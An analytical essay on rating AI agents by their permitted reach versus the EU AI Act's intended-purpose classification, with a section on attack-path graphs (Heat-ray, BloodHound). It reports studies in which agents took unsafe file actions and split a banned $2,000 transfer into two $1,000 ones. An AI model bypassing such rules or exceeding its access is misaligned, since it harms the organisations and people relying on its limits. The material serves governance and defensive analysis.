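# Rating AI agents by what they can reach rather than by their intended purpose

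## Two ways to rate an agent's risk

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps by calling tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the system can call, for instance to search a database or send an email. A system that looks up an account, resets the password and emails the owner is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to reset a password is not. Possible uses of agents in large organisations include calendar management, policy drafting, security work and software deployment, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

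Some of these agents could do serious damage and others almost none, so regulators and the organisations that run agents want to tell them apart before anything goes wrong. One way is to rate an agent by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. Whoever then uses the system under their own authority, such as a hospital or a bank, is the deployer. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mostly rates risk by intended purpose.

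The alternative is to look at an agent's reach, which is everything it could read, change or trigger, directly or through a chain of other accounts, agents and systems. The security industry often calls this the agent's "blast radius". A reach rating is a risk level that someone assigns to a deployed agent based on its reach, regardless of the product description. The idea comes from identity security, the branch of computer security that deals with which accounts can do what.

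### The parts of a deployed agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and traditional software. The model is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and responds to text with text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself.

The model's actions are carried out by a layer of ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness passes the model the user's request, the standing instructions and the results of earlier steps. The model returns text, which may include a request to call a tool with particular inputs. The harness checks the request, runs it if its rules allow, and returns the result to the model, which then produces more text. Any sizeable task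 takes many rounds. Many agents also have a memory that lasts between sessions.

The instructions are also text, which might tell the model to act as a polite assistant for the personnel department and list the subjects it should stick to. They influence which tools the model tries to use, but they don't remove any. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research analyst agent that may still be technically able to construct a valid order to a broker. If the agent isn't supposed to trade, another part of the system has to stop the order.

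Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something by writing files, sending emails or running commands. Most tools connect to a system that requires a login, so the agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let software act as a given account. The acting identity is the account under which a system carries out an agent's action. It doesn't have to belong to the person who made the request.

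According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its kit for building agents, an employee who builds an agent can attach a tool using their own login. Anyone who chats with the agent then works through the builder's account, and might retrieve data or perform actions that only the builder is allowed to. Administrators can forbid this and make each user sign in, but then agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because no user is there to sign in. Both the builder's login and user sign-in are allowed by default.

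Practices elsewhere seem even looser. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, describes people giving agents their own personal and work passwords, developers giving agents long-lived keys to a whole service when the agents need only part of it, and agents running on laptops with all of the owner's permissions. In each case, the agent got whatever access was convenient at setup.

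The last part is everything the tools connect to, including file stores, databases, mail systems, other agents, and the systems those connect to in turn. It is the easiest part to overlook, since the deployer may not have built any of it with an agent in mind.

### One model, different dangers

Bisconti and colleagues write an agentic system as S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment, and treat safety as a property of all three together. Much of the argument needs no experiment. The same model cannot corrupt a file if its harness offers no way to write files, can reach only one folder if it is confined there, and can do nearly anything its account can if it has a command line. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the scope of an agent's permissions determines how much damage its capabilities can do.

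Experiments show that the installation also affects how a model uses its access. The benchmark in *Boiling the Frog* puts an agent in a simulated office workspace, starts with harmless edits and later introduces a risky request, such as one that would weaken a safety rule. A run counts as a failure only if a file ends up in a state that the researchers had defined as unsafe. Across nine models, the failure rate was 44.4%. The researchers then tested some models in other harnesses. Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate changed little, from 20.5% to 24.4% in Claude Code. GPT-5.3's rate fell to 3.8% in a version of OpenAI's Codex harness, but it also did less of the harmless work, so the low rate may partly reflect inactivity. *HarnessRisk* (2026), which tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 workflows, found that the ranking of models by safety can change substantially from one harness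 to another.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B in a toy bank that limited transfers to $1,000 each and banned splitting larger sums. For each model, they kept the requests and rules fixed and varied only the tools. In a plain chat, one model refused to move $2,000 as an "internal correction" and cited the limit, but when given a transfer tool it sent $1,000 twice. Overall, Llama 3.1 never gave rule-breaking advice in text, but with tools it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of the plainest scenarios and 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. The text-only version had no way to move money, so the test compares what a model says with what it does. Both models are also old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. Still, the result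 is evidence against testing a model only as a chatbot and applying the verdict to every agent built on it.

A connection left open by accident can matter as much as a tool. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) traced how exercises that should have run in isolation reached real systems through an open internet connection, and concluded that isolation would have prevented the incidents.

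### Permission and authority

An agent's tools and logins show its direct permissions, which are the actions a system allows the agent's own account to take in one step. A list of these permissions can badly understate what the agent can bring about. Computer scientists explained why decades ago in research on capability systems, where a program can use an object only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that object.

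In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) distinguished a program's permission, which is what it may do to the things it can access directly, from its authority, which covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder, who in 1979 had separated *de jure* from *de facto* transfers of information.

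The standard example comes from Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), and uses `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems list their user accounts. Bob has no permission to write to the file, but he may talk to Alice, who may write to it and who writes any text he asks for. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file, though this appears on no list of his permissions. An administrator can look up whether Bob may talk to Alice and whether Alice may write to the file. But whether Alice does as Bob asks depends on how she behaves, and if Alice is a program, someone has to read the program to find out.

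Two programs can also do the same job with very different authority. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands for copying a file. `cp` receives the names of two files, and since the user might name any file, it has to run with the power to open every file the user can. With `cat` and redirection, the system opens the two files first and passes in only those, so `cat` needs access to nothing else. (In practice `cat` also runs with all the user's power, though it doesn't need it.) Anyone rating the two commands by purpose would give them the same score.

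Their other example is a game of Solitaire, which needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps a file for saved games. On an ordinary computer, though, the game could read the user's email and sell the contents without breaking any of the operating system's rules. This is the idea behind permitted reach, which is what an agent can reach through its existing permissions and connections, without breaking into anything.

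Authority depends on behaviour, which is hard to predict, so Miller and Shapiro settled for a bound on it. An analyst looks only at who may access and talk to whom, and assumes that every program in between will pass on any request. This reliably rules out some effects, but shows only that others are possible. If the analyst then reads some of the programs and finds that one refuses certain requests, the bound tightens. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority and of the bounds on each. Reach is best understood as a bound of this kind, covering what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does.

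The case for working with a bound is stronger for AI agents than for the programs Miller had in mind, because an agent chooses its steps as it runs and there is no finished program to read. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, supports this with a formal result. An agent could be instructed to simulate an arbitrary computer program and to delete everything if and only if that program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether an agent was safe could therefore also tell whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every conceivable agent, but it doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular agent well enough, so it probably matters less in practice than its wording suggests. It is still a reason to assume the worst about the agent and save the careful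 reading for the ordinary software behind it.

Identity security specialists draw the same relationships as a permission graph. Its nodes are accounts, agents, systems and data, and its edges show that one node can control, act as or affect another. An attack path is a chain of edges from a starting point to something valuable, such as the short chain from Bob through Alice to the password file.

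Recent papers on agents often use "authority" to mean what an agent is entitled to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses it that way and has a separate symbol for the set of actions the agent is technically capable of. Miller's "authority" is closer to that set of actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the entitlement sense when it recommends asking whose authority an agent exercises, for what task and through which chain of delegation, as well as which credential it uses.

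### Agents A and B

Two invented agents show how far the ratings can diverge.

Agent A is a help desk assistant for a company's staff. It answers questions about leave and opens support tickets. Its three tools search the company wiki, create tickets, and start a workflow that updates employee records. Similar products exist. Microsoft's *Announcing General Availability of the Employee Self-Service Agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes an agent that tells employees their leave balance, submits tickets, updates profiles and hands conversations to other agents. According to Microsoft, the agent can change an employee's phone number and home address in Workday, a widely used personnel system.

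Agent B ranks job applicants. It reads one folder of applications and writes one ranked list for a recruiter. It has no other tools.

A rule based on purpose rates B as riskier than A. Recruitment affects people's livelihoods, and the EU AI Act counts the screening of job applicants among its high-risk uses, while answering questions about leave sounds like clerical work. A rule based on reach may well reverse the order. B can read one folder and write one file. A has no permission to edit an employee record, but it may start a workflow that does, which puts A in Bob's position and the workflow in Alice's. If the workflow accepts only a new phone number for the employee who is asking, A's reach through it is modest. If it accepts any change to any employee's record, A can in effect make any such change, although its product description wouldn't suggest this.

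The reversal doesn't prove that the purpose-based rule is wrong about B. A biased ranking could keep people from getting jobs even if B stays inside its one folder and one file. The harm would pass through the recruiter, and a permission graph has no edge for a person's trust in a list. Miller's definition is arguably broader here, since a recruiter who always follows the list is acting as B's proxy, much as Alice acts as Bob's.

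So it is an open question which rating better predicts the harm agents do, and the answer could differ by type of harm.

People also have to be able to work out a reach rating. A's three tools lead into systems with their own accounts and rules, possibly under different administrators, and the chain may continue well past the employee records. According to Miller and Shapiro, a 1976 result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which nobody can calculate how permissions might spread. They point out that it does not show this for all rules, though readers often think it does. The result leaves open whether the systems behind a typical office agent allow a usable calculation.

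A correct answer may not stay correct. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory of each agent's tools, credentials, memory and external actions, which reviewers would inspect before deployment and again at each release. But an administrator can widen what A's workflow accepts without changing A. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can limit an agent to the least access its job requires when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions the job will involve. Anyone who rates agents by reach has a similar problem, because the rating has to stay accurate while the permissions, and the systems behind them, keep changing.

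## How the EU AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, which the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, calls unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring, and imposes few or no requirements on systems at the bottom. Most of its detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, so the main question for anyone who builds or runs an agent is usually whether the agent is high-risk.

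The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them, although the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. An agent therefore goes through the same classification process as a credit-scoring program.

The fullest guide to that classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported, and published the draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission had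 apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Its account of an 18 November meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), doesn't mention the guidelines, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no adoption among the developments up to 24 November. The final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from it.

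The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says one reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. There is no record yet of how the high-risk classification works in practice, so arguments about it rest mostly on the Act's text.

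### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use. Because the definition rests on what the provider has written, nobody has to examine a running system to establish its purpose, and a customer's private plans don't count. The European Commission asks providers to describe the system's functions and state its scope unambiguously.

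Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways, one of which depends on product-safety law. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or if the system is itself such a product. In either case, those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as one example of a safety component. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that "safety component" has its own meaning in the Act, so a provider can't settle the question by looking the term up in the product law. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, concludes that the draft guidelines treat more AI in regulated products as high-risk than businesses may have assumed. Still, few office agents are likely to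 be safety components.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only a system intended for one of the listed uses, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness, is high-risk by this route. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission must review it every year and can add to it under certain conditions.

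For this route, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". Adding a human who makes the final decision doesn't change the classification. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market or into service, so the classification doesn't depend on whether anyone has used it.

A system isn't high-risk just because of what it could do, either. A footnote in the draft discusses software that evaluates bids for a contract. Such software could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, which would come close to selecting a worker, but that possibility alone doesn't make it high-risk. It does fall on the high-risk list if in practice it selects or excludes the person instead of the proposal. So the Commission considers effects only when they resemble a listed use.

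### The exemption for minor tasks

A system can match a listed use and still avoid high-risk status. Under Article 6(3), its provider may exempt it if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
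- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision, and the European Commission wants it read narrowly. In its examples, software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders may be exempt, but not if it labels some of them as more useful than others. A system that writes job descriptions is exempt if the recruiter supplies the list of required skills, but not if the system comes up with them itself.

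A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Act has no separate test of how dangerous a system is, so a system that meets one of the conditions and doesn't profile anyone may be exempt even if some risk remains. National authorities can re-examine the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

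### Agents A and B under the Act

Agent B, which ranks job applicants, is easy to classify. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles B: a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a ranking, such as a "top 5", which they can override. The Commission considers this tool high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

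The exemption doesn't cover B. Ranking involves a value judgement, so it isn't a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a particular candidate goes beyond preparation. B very likely also profiles the applicants, since it uses their personal data to judge their suitability.

B's access does not affect its classification under the Act. B would be high-risk whether it could reach only its one folder or the whole personnel system. A version of B that only converted applications into a common format could be exempt, even if it used the same folder and login.

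Agent A, the help desk assistant, is probably not high-risk. The employment area of Annex III also covers managing people at work, including allocating tasks, monitoring performance, and deciding on promotion, pay or dismissal. Answering questions about leave, opening tickets and passing on updates to employee records don't seem to fall under any of these. A would still be subject to the Act's transparency rules for systems that interact with people, which have applied since August 2026.

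The workflow behind A doesn't affect its classification. Even if the workflow let A change anyone's salary, the provider still wouldn't intend A to make decisions about pay. Under the draft, a system "cannot be classified as high-risk" through Annex III unless its intended purposes include a listed use.

Providers that claim the exemption for a system that matches a listed use must still document and register that system. System A matches no listed use, so its provider doesn't have to do either, which leaves less of a record than there would be for an exempt system.

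### Misuse and changes of purpose

People won't always use A as its provider intends. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition seems well suited to agents, which often take instructions from one another. Foreseeable misuse wouldn't normally make A high-risk, though, because classification depends on the intended purpose and misuse is by definition outside it. It mostly matters after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system has to address it in risk management under Article 9.

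Under Article 25(1), a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a company that began using A to score employees for promotion based on their support tickets would become the provider of a high-risk system.

The new provider might struggle to meet those obligations, since it didn't build A and may know little about how A works. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Digital Omnibus is meant to help. The original provider has to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. It is exempt from all of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. That exception is generous, and any cautious provider will presumably put such a sentence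 in its terms.

Increasing a system's reach has no comparable effect. If an administrator connects A to the payroll system but everyone still uses A for leave and tickets, its purpose does not change. Article 25 also covers substantial modifications, but only to systems that are already high-risk. A could therefore gain a great deal of access without anyone having to reclassify it.

### The case for rating by purpose

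Rating by purpose has advantages, some of which would be hard to match with a rating based on reach, even though the Act's treatment of agents like A can look careless.

Classifying by purpose lets a provider rate a system before selling it, when the provider knows what it built the system for but not what customers will connect it to. If a hundred companies buy the system, each will connect it to its own workflow, so its reach will differ from one company to the next. Rating it by reach would take a hundred assessments, and the customers would have to make most of them. Rating it by purpose gives a single answer that holds in every member state. An authority can also check that answer fairly easily by reading the manual and the sales pages, without access to anybody's network.

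Classifying systems by purpose also fits the law the EU already had. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act's assessment procedures follow EU product-safety law, which deals with products before they reach the market. The duties that come with high-risk status also depend on purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires knowing what the system is supposed to get right. B's permissions, for example, would not show whether its rankings are accurate. Even if the law selected high-risk systems by reach, applying these duties would still require knowing each system's purpose.

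Intended purpose can also reveal types of harm that a technical measurement leaves out. The European Commission justifies its treatment of recruitment by pointing out that hiring is the main way into the labour market, and that employers have more power and information than applicants. The version of B that ranks applicants and the version that converts their files would look identical on a permission graph, but only the ranking is likely to deprive someone of an interview.

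Most systems, even within the eight areas, aren't meant for a use on the list, so their providers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements. A reach rating might be less selective, since many ordinary office agents can read email and change files.

These arguments are strongest for a system like B, which has one job that its provider can describe in advance. They are weaker for agents that people buy because they can do almost anything.

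### Agents without a single purpose

A provider might sell an office agent as help with everyday work. The agent can browse the web, read and write files, and send email. An employee might have it sort receipts in the morning and shortlist job applicants in the afternoon.

Without further guidance, this agent's intended purpose is hard to determine. Gardhouse and colleagues say the law is unsettled on whether a provider can avoid high-risk status simply by describing a use outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. They worry that agents with serious effects will fall outside the Act's core duties.

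They trace the problem to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each party in the supply chain has a clearly separate role. Because an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and surroundings it gets later, they argue that providers can't finish managing those risks before the sale.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with a vending machine business that Anthropic had its Claude model run. At the offices of the Wall Street Journal, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. They note that the losses were trivial. But shopkeeping isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and purchasing for a large manufacturer doesn't appear to be one either. A purchasing agent with the same weaknesses and a budget of millions would probably get the same classification as the vending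 machine agent.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw". They argue that an agent works out its steps as it runs, so its original developer can't foresee them. They also argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an openly available model, adds software that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database.

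Neither argument fully succeeds. The Act requires providers to foresee uses, not every step, and a provider can often foresee that people will use an office agent to screen CVs without knowing which files it will open first. The deployer with the database has built a new system and put it into service, so under the Act's own definitions it is arguably the provider of that system and responsible for it. But that doesn't make the system high-risk. If its stated purpose is to answer questions about stock levels, it can have access to the whole database and still not be listed as high-risk. Osmond and Jego have a stronger case when they complain that legal definitions overlook permissions, isolation and the software around the model.

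Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. Part of their article builds on *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report that Oueslati wrote there with Robin Staes-Polet, so the two aren't independent. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society and other signatories argued that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter is about the most advanced general-purpose models, but the same objection applies to Article 6, where providers classify their own systems using documents they wrote themselves.

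In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission tries to close the gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose also includes high-risk uses, so the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

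For the office agent, this reverses the default, because a provider can no longer stay off the list by being vague, and vagueness now counts against it. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity", and it is probably the best answer available without changing the Act. It also makes capability indirectly relevant, since what a system can do helps to show which uses are foreseeable.

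But the provider still controls the classification through what it writes. If it clearly excludes all Annex III uses in the manual, the contract and the website, and stops advertising the agent to recruiters, the agent would most likely not be high-risk, even though it keeps every tool and permission it had. The draft says that a disclaimer fails where the provider's presentation "effectively provides for or promotes" high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues read the paragraph a little more strictly, so that a disclaimer fails where the provider's materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

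The rule can also be too broad. It would classify a general chatbot with no tools, sold for any purpose, as high-risk on the same grounds as an agent with an administrator's password. That may be the right result for someone worried about biased hiring advice, but the rule doesn't distinguish the chatbot from the agent by how much damage each could do to a company's systems.

If the manual forbids using an agent for recruitment and one employee asks it to shortlist applicants anyway, this could be foreseeable misuse, or the employer could have changed the intended purpose and become a provider. The draft doesn't say how much unauthorised use would change the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

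### Several agents as one system

Providers could also try to avoid high-risk status by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft is meant to prevent this. If several AI systems are part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. The same principle applies to agents that work together if their linked actions jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose.

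Three agents could replace B. One would extract qualifications from CVs, another would compare them with the job description, and the third would write the shortlist. The first agent alone might qualify for the exemption. But together the three agents rank applicants, so they are one high-risk system and the exemption does not apply.

Paragraph 75 extends beyond a single agent to the chain it belongs to, but it groups agents by their shared purpose rather than by what they can reach. If A can pass requests to a payroll agent, which can send bank details to a payment agent, a message to A might end up redirecting someone's salary. A permission graph would connect all three agents. Under paragraph 75 they would remain separate, because redirecting salaries is not a listed use and nobody intends it.

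Conversely, two screening agents could count as one system under the draft because of their joint outputs, even though a graph of accounts and permissions would show no edge between them. This could happen if a recruiter copied the results of one agent into the other by hand.

Joining systems by purpose is practical because, in most companies, nearly every system eventually connects to nearly every other one. A legal rule that joined them by connection could turn the whole network into a single AI system whose provider would be hard to identify. Security teams can work with a graph that size because they only want to find the dangerous paths in it, but a regulator has to decide where one product ends and the next begins.

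Paragraph 90 of the draft is less carefully worded. It removes the exemption from a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without the condition about a shared purpose. Read literally, this would remove the exemption from a tool for converting CVs simply because someone connected it to agents. The Commission probably doesn't intend this. The paragraph refers back to paragraph 72, which is about the meaning of "natural persons", and presumably should refer to paragraph 75. Even the literal reading would only affect systems that already match a listed use, so A's connections would still make no difference.

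### Where the Act looks at capability

Besides classifying systems by purpose, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which underlie most agents. According to the European Parliament, these rules depend on what the models can do. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could therefore cause significant, large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

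The European Commission states that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates the model as posing systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII. The provider then has to assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the Code requires providers to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to evaluate models in realistic setups, including as part of larger systems with tools.

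All of this concerns what a model can do with tools in general, not the credentials that a particular company gives to a particular agent. Agents A and B could run on the same model, and the rules on systemic risk would treat that model the same way whatever each agent could reach. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that a model's provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only from a specific combination of tools and environment.

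The deployer is better placed to examine that combination, and the Act sometimes requires it to. Uuk reports that from 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. But this duty also depends on the system's purpose. A company that installs A could find out what its workflow accepts and which records that puts within reach, but the Act gives it little reason to do so because A is not listed in Annex III.

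## How identity security calculates attack paths

Security teams already trace what people's accounts can reach in networks with tens of thousands of accounts. They could use the same method to trace Agent A's access through its workflow.

Identity security teams need a method for calculating attack paths because permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a company lets its service desk reset passwords, including that of an engineer who manages a file server. A network administrator then signs in to that server to install an update. Anyone who gets hold of a service desk account can now reset the engineer's password, sign in as the engineer, take over the file server, and use the administrator's login from there to control the rest of the network. An auditor who checked each permission separately would probably approve them all.

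The last step works because of how computers keep users signed in. Many Windows networks identify users with a system called Kerberos. When someone signs in, the computer receives a ticket that lets it act for that person without asking for the password again. Anyone who controls the computer can use the ticket too. *Heat-ray*, a 2009 Microsoft paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, calls the resulting chain an "identity snowball attack". The attack exploits no flaw in Kerberos. The paper attributes it to "locally reasonable decisions" to grant access, which large organisations had no tools to examine together.

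### From attack stages to accounts

Drawing such chains as a graph is an older idea. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler proposed a program that would build an "attack graph" of a network in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, and credited the idea to their colleague Fred Cohen. Security scanners at the time checked each machine against a list of risky settings but didn't work out how an attacker could combine them.

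Each node in Phillips and Swiler's graph represents a stage of an attack, defined by which machines the attacker has got into, with what privileges, and what they have changed so far. An edge is a single action that leads from one stage to the next, and it can carry a probability of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a path is the product of the probabilities along it. Giving each edge with probability *p* a length of −log *p* turns that product into a sum, so the shortest path is the attack most likely to succeed. Standard route-finding algorithms can find it quickly.

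The size of the graph is a problem. If a stage records *n* yes-or-no facts about the network, there can be 2ⁿ stages, so thirty facts allow more than a billion. Phillips and Swiler admitted that they hadn't built a graph of realistic size. A later tool that also represented whole stages had the same problem. Ou, Boyer and McQueen tested it on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (2006), and it took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million edges.

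Most of those stages are unnecessary because an attacker who controls an account doesn't normally have to give it up to make the next move, so the order in which they collect accounts hardly matters. Researchers call this assumption monotonicity. It means the graph needs only one node for each thing the attacker might control, not one for each combination.

Heat-ray's graph is of this simpler kind. Its nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and an edge means that whoever controls the node at its start can also control the node at its end. There are four types:

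| Edge | Why it gives control | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Machine to account | The account's owner has signed in to the machine | 130,796 |
| Account to group | Members have all the group's rights | 3,695,878 |
| Account to machine | The account is an administrator of the machine | 309,182 |
| Group to machine | The group's members are administrators of the machine | 380,320 |

The numbers come from a single unnamed organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. The organisation had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups. The data came from login records, a scan of every machine for its administrators, and network logs used to match the login records with the scan results.

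Dunagan and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 machines that somebody had signed in to, and counted how many others an intruder could take over from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could take over more than 1,000 machines. The researchers capped the count for confidentiality, so the exact numbers are unknown.

This count assumes that people keep signing in to the same machines, so that a patient intruder eventually gets every ticket. The researchers also tried assumptions that favour the defender, in which no login ever recurs and tickets disappear at once. Even under these assumptions, the median intruder in this organisation, starting from 100 random machines, took over more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

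Heat-ray was a research system. Its method spread through BloodHound, a free program that Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released in 2016. Their slides, *Finding Our Path*, list Heat-ray first among earlier work. BloodHound maps Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of the users, groups and computers in a Windows network.

BloodHound was created by red teamers, whom companies hire to test their defenses by attacking them. The abstract of their 2016 DEF CON launch talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, describes how tedious it was to find an attack path by hand. The tester collected some credentials, checked what they opened, moved there and started again, and saw the whole path only at the end, when there might have been a shorter one. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins says BloodHound finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks. He quotes John Lambert's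 explanation of why attackers kept winning: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs."

### The calculation

An analyst begins by collecting the data. For the first version of BloodHound, this meant group memberships, local administrator rights and the sessions of signed-in users (Robbins, 2016, *BloodHound Graph Design*). The current version covers dozens of relationships.

The next step is to decide which relationships count as edges and which way they point. *OpenGraph Graph Theory*, a guide from SpecterOps, the company that develops BloodHound, uses group membership as its example. The edge runs from the member to the group, because members gain all the rights of the group, while the group has no control over its members. If the group has full control of a company's domain, meaning all the accounts and computers that one directory manages, then each member has a path through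 the group to the domain, even though no permission connects the member to the domain directly.

SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* calls a relationship, or edge, traversable if whoever controls its start can gain enough control of its end to use the edges that lead on from there. The right to reset someone's password is traversable because an attacker can use it to sign in as that person and use their access. BloodHound uses only traversable edges when it looks for paths. For a reach rating, this rule is probably too strict about the final step, because an agent that can read a salary file has reached something valuable even if the file gives it no further access.

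The search itself is short. It keeps a list of the nodes it has reached and a queue of nodes it still has to explore:

1. Put the starting node on the list and in the queue.
2. Take a node out of the queue and look at every edge that leads out of it.
3. If an edge leads to a node that isn't on the list yet, add that node to the list and the queue.
4. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

*Heat-ray* gives a small example of a search for what an intruder could reach from an employee's desktop computer. The employee has signed in to the desktop, so the search adds her account. Her account is an administrator of her laptop and a member of a project group, so the search adds both. The group's members are administrators of a test computer, so the search adds that too. It ends there because neither the laptop nor the test computer gives access to anything new. The intruder can reach the test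 computer even though the employee's account has rights to it only through the group.

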